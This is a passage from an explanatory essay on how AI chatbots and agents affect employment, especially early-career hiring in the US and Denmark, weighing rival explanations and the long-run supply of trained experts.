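Young people's employment also fell in several Danish occupations exposed to AI, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. At the upper end of the margin of error, those workplaces account for 0.14 percentage points of a 0.6-point fall in the early-career share of jobs.

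The content of work changed more than the amount. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI policies had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% elsewhere. Most users put the time they saved into other tasks. Users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. People often change occupation for better pay, so that figure does not measure the chatbots' effect on earnings.

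The American and Danish results may differ because "adoption" means something different in each. A firm that hires an integrator is changing how it works, whereas a Danish employer could count as encouraging chatbots just by telling staff to try them. But even the Danish workplaces that combined encouragement with their own chatbots and training employed as many people as before. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before agents were widely used.

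### Unemployment and observed exposure

Most exposure scores measure what AI could do. *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), by Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory, proposed a measure called observed exposure, which is based on what people use AI to do. A task counts if an LLM could in theory speed it up and people often use Claude for it at work. Tasks that Claude does outright get full weight, and tasks people do with its help get half. An occupation's score also depends on how much time each task takes. If claims handlers spent 40% of their time on tasks that Claude does outright and 20% on tasks it helps with, their observed exposure would be 40% + 10% = 50%.

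LLMs could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure was 33%. Programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of workers scored zero. The measure excludes work that people do with other companies' models, so it probably understates how much work AI does.

Massenkoff and McCrory then used a monthly government survey of households to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with that among workers who scored zero. The gap between the two groups had hardly changed since late 2022. The method could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point, so it would have picked up a white-collar recession that raised unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, reports that McCrory repeated the comparison in July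 with newer data and again found no relative rise.

Hiring of young people was an exception. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower, on average, than in 2022, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Those who were not hired may not be counted as unemployed in an exposed occupation, because the survey records no previous occupation for someone who has never had a job, and others may have stayed in education or taken different work.

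Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoided that problem by looking at graduates aged 22 to 25 whatever their occupation. Their unemployment always rises in summer, when a new class enters the market, but the rise in 2026 was no larger than usual. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase. These findings are compatible with the ADP records, in which total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only 2% because hiring in other occupations made up most of the difference.

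The latest official figures are hard to interpret. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment fell to 4.0%, partly because people left the workforce, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year and prices by 3.7%, so the average hour's pay bought slightly less. Monthly totals like these cannot separate the effects of AI from those of other pressures on employers, such as the high interest rates and inflation mentioned in CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

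### Interest rates, overhiring and outsourcing

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. Either could have made it harder for young people to find work in jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared young people's employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, after adjusting for several other possible causes.

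| Adjustment | Shortfall in the most exposed fifth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Scope for remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. The adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, which may be a poor guide to office work in 2022. Tucker estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment, but finds no evidence that they explain the sudden fall in hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted AI had not reacted more strongly than others to earlier surprises in monetary policy.

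Overhiring in technology also explains little. The estimate barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and it shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms. A slump confined to the technology industry could not directly affect most young graduates, since only about one in ten works there, according to EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026).

Remote work could matter because employers find it harder to train beginners at a distance, and because jobs that people can do from home are easier to send abroad. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring, and Fairlie and Wu found some relation between remote work and graduate unemployment in 2026. But young people's employment also fell behind in exposed occupations that need people on site,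 such as bank tellers and receptionists. Outsourcing can't easily explain that, so the question is still open.

Education is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss, because adjusting for it halves the gap. Employers may have lost interest in recent graduates for reasons other than AI, such as the schooling they missed in the pandemic. But formal education mostly teaches written knowledge, which is what LLMs reproduce best. If AI hurts graduates for that reason, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 9 to about 18 points, or lower if other causes contribute.

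The timing raises a further doubt, because young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was falling before ChatGPT existed, after an unusually strong period early in the pandemic. Of the fall of about 30 points from the 2020 peak, 13 reversed that boom. The other 17 took employment below its earlier level, which a return to normal would not explain. Low hiring also hurts new graduates more than other people, even when nobody is losing a job, and EPI considers the low rate of hiring a major cause of their difficulties.

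### Two explanations for the missing juniors

Even if AI caused the whole decline, either position could explain it. Suppose an insurance team has six juniors who check claims and four seniors who decide them, and the insurer replaces only three of the juniors who leave.

On the replacement view, software now does half the checks and the remaining staff work as before. On the reorganisation view, the insurer has changed the process so that seniors work directly from the software's summaries and phone customers themselves, which leaves less for juniors to do. The insurer's payroll would list three juniors and four seniors on either view. A different insurer with the same software might have kept all six juniors and let them settle simple claims.

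The simplest task model does not explain why experienced workers escaped the losses. Exposure scores rate whole occupations, so a forecast based on them predicts similar losses at every age. Hosseini and Lichtinger revise the model by assuming that juniors do the simpler tasks within an occupation. They support this with job advertisements, in which firms that adopted AI have increasingly dropped AI-exposed tasks from junior posts but not from senior ones. This is the best direct evidence for replacement. But when an advertisement for a junior post no longer includes checking claims, we cannot tell from it whether software now checks them alone or a senior does so with its help.

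They also checked whether senior tasks had moved into junior job advertisements and found no measurable change. That counts against one version of the reorganisation claim, in which AI lets less experienced staff take over harder decisions. However, advertisements may lag behind what people do at work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks outright. In occupations where people mostly work with Claude, it did not fall in the same way, and employment of workers over 40 tended to rise. This could support the task model, but defenders of reorganisation can answer that firms choose whether to hand a task to AI or share it. They would need to show that firms facing the same costs choose differently, because otherwise the choice adds nothing to the task model's prediction.

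The Danish study also poses a problem for the reorganisation side. The weak form of its claim holds that the arrangement of work determines how large AI's effects are. Danish workplaces with very different AI policies had different amounts of new work but the same staffing and pay. The study does not rule out the weak form, because it did not measure output or who made which decisions, and because two years may have been too short.

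### Delay and the electric motor

Defenders of task replacement also say that two years is too short to refute their forecast. Employers had chatbots in 2024 and now have agents that can finish a day's work. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise during the early stages of automation and fall only later, so steady pay today would not rule out a later fall.

Without a date, no evidence could count against this reply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, which means by May 2030 at the latest. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory does not expect AI to have raised unemployment noticeably by mid-2027, which is compatible with Amodei's forecast. The deadline for Hinton's forecast about radiologists has already passed.

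People who favour the reorganisation view explain the delay with a comparison from "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), by the economic historian Paul David. Early factories ran every machine from one steam engine, through shafts and belts. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The big gains came decades later, after engineers gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines to suit the flow of work.

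Humlum and Vestergaard relate their results to this history and to the "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity dips before it rises. Suppose 100 claims staff settle 10,000 claims a month. If ten of them spend six months redesigning the process, the department settles only 9,000 a month during that time. If the new process then lets everyone work 20% faster, it settles 12,000 a month. An economist who measured output in the third month would conclude that AI had made the department less productive.

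The comparison with factories is a good reason to expect slow gains in output but a weak argument about jobs. If a department's 100 people can settle 12,000 claims but it still receives only 10,000, it needs only about 83 of them. If firms have to reorganise before AI saves much labour, job losses will also come late, which is what the replacement side expects. Firms may also reorganise faster than factories did. A new factory layout often required a new building, whereas Allianz had Nemo running in under 100 days.

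The fall in junior hiring began in early 2023, when LLMs could replace few whole jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest, but could not test directly, that employers stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over because it is easier not to recruit people than to dismiss them later. If so, neither automated tasks nor reorganised work caused the early decline, and hiring could recover if employers have overestimated AI. This might also explain the Danish result, because firms that had not adopted chatbots could have hired less for the same reason, leaving no difference between them and the adopters.

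### Where future experts would come from

In the ADP records, mid-career and senior employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Juniors used to gain this knowledge by doing the work that firms now give to AI.

Firms paid for this training without much noticing. Suppose a junior adjuster earns $50,000 a year and does checks worth $50,000, so the training costs the insurer nothing. If software lowers the value of those checks to $20,000, each junior costs the insurer $30,000 a year, or $90,000 over three years of training. If the trained adjuster then does work worth $110,000 a year for a salary of $80,000, the insurer recovers the $90,000 in another three years. But a rival that trained nobody can offer the adjuster $100,000 as soon as the training ends. Each insurer would therefore rather hire experts than train them, and if they all do this, there will be too few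 experts to hire.

Juniors could in principle pay for their own training by accepting lower wages. In this example they would have to live on $20,000 a year, which few could afford.

A shortage would take years to appear. Suppose an industry has 1,000 experts, of whom 50 retire each year. It hires 100 juniors a year, and half of them become experts after five years. If hiring falls by 19%, the size of the gap in the ADP records, the number of experts stays at 1,000 for five years and then drops by nine or ten a year. Fifteen years after the cut, the industry has about 905 experts. Nobody could tell from senior employment in 2026 whether this process had begun.

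The industry might not need the other 95. AI could let each expert handle more cases, or teach juniors faster by having them practise on thousands of old claims. Rising pay for experts would also give firms and young people more reason to invest in training. And if agents learn to do the experts' work within fifteen years, firms that trained no one will have saved money. An insurer that stops hiring juniors is in effect betting on this. If it is wrong, it can start hiring again within weeks, but its recruits will still need five years to become experts.
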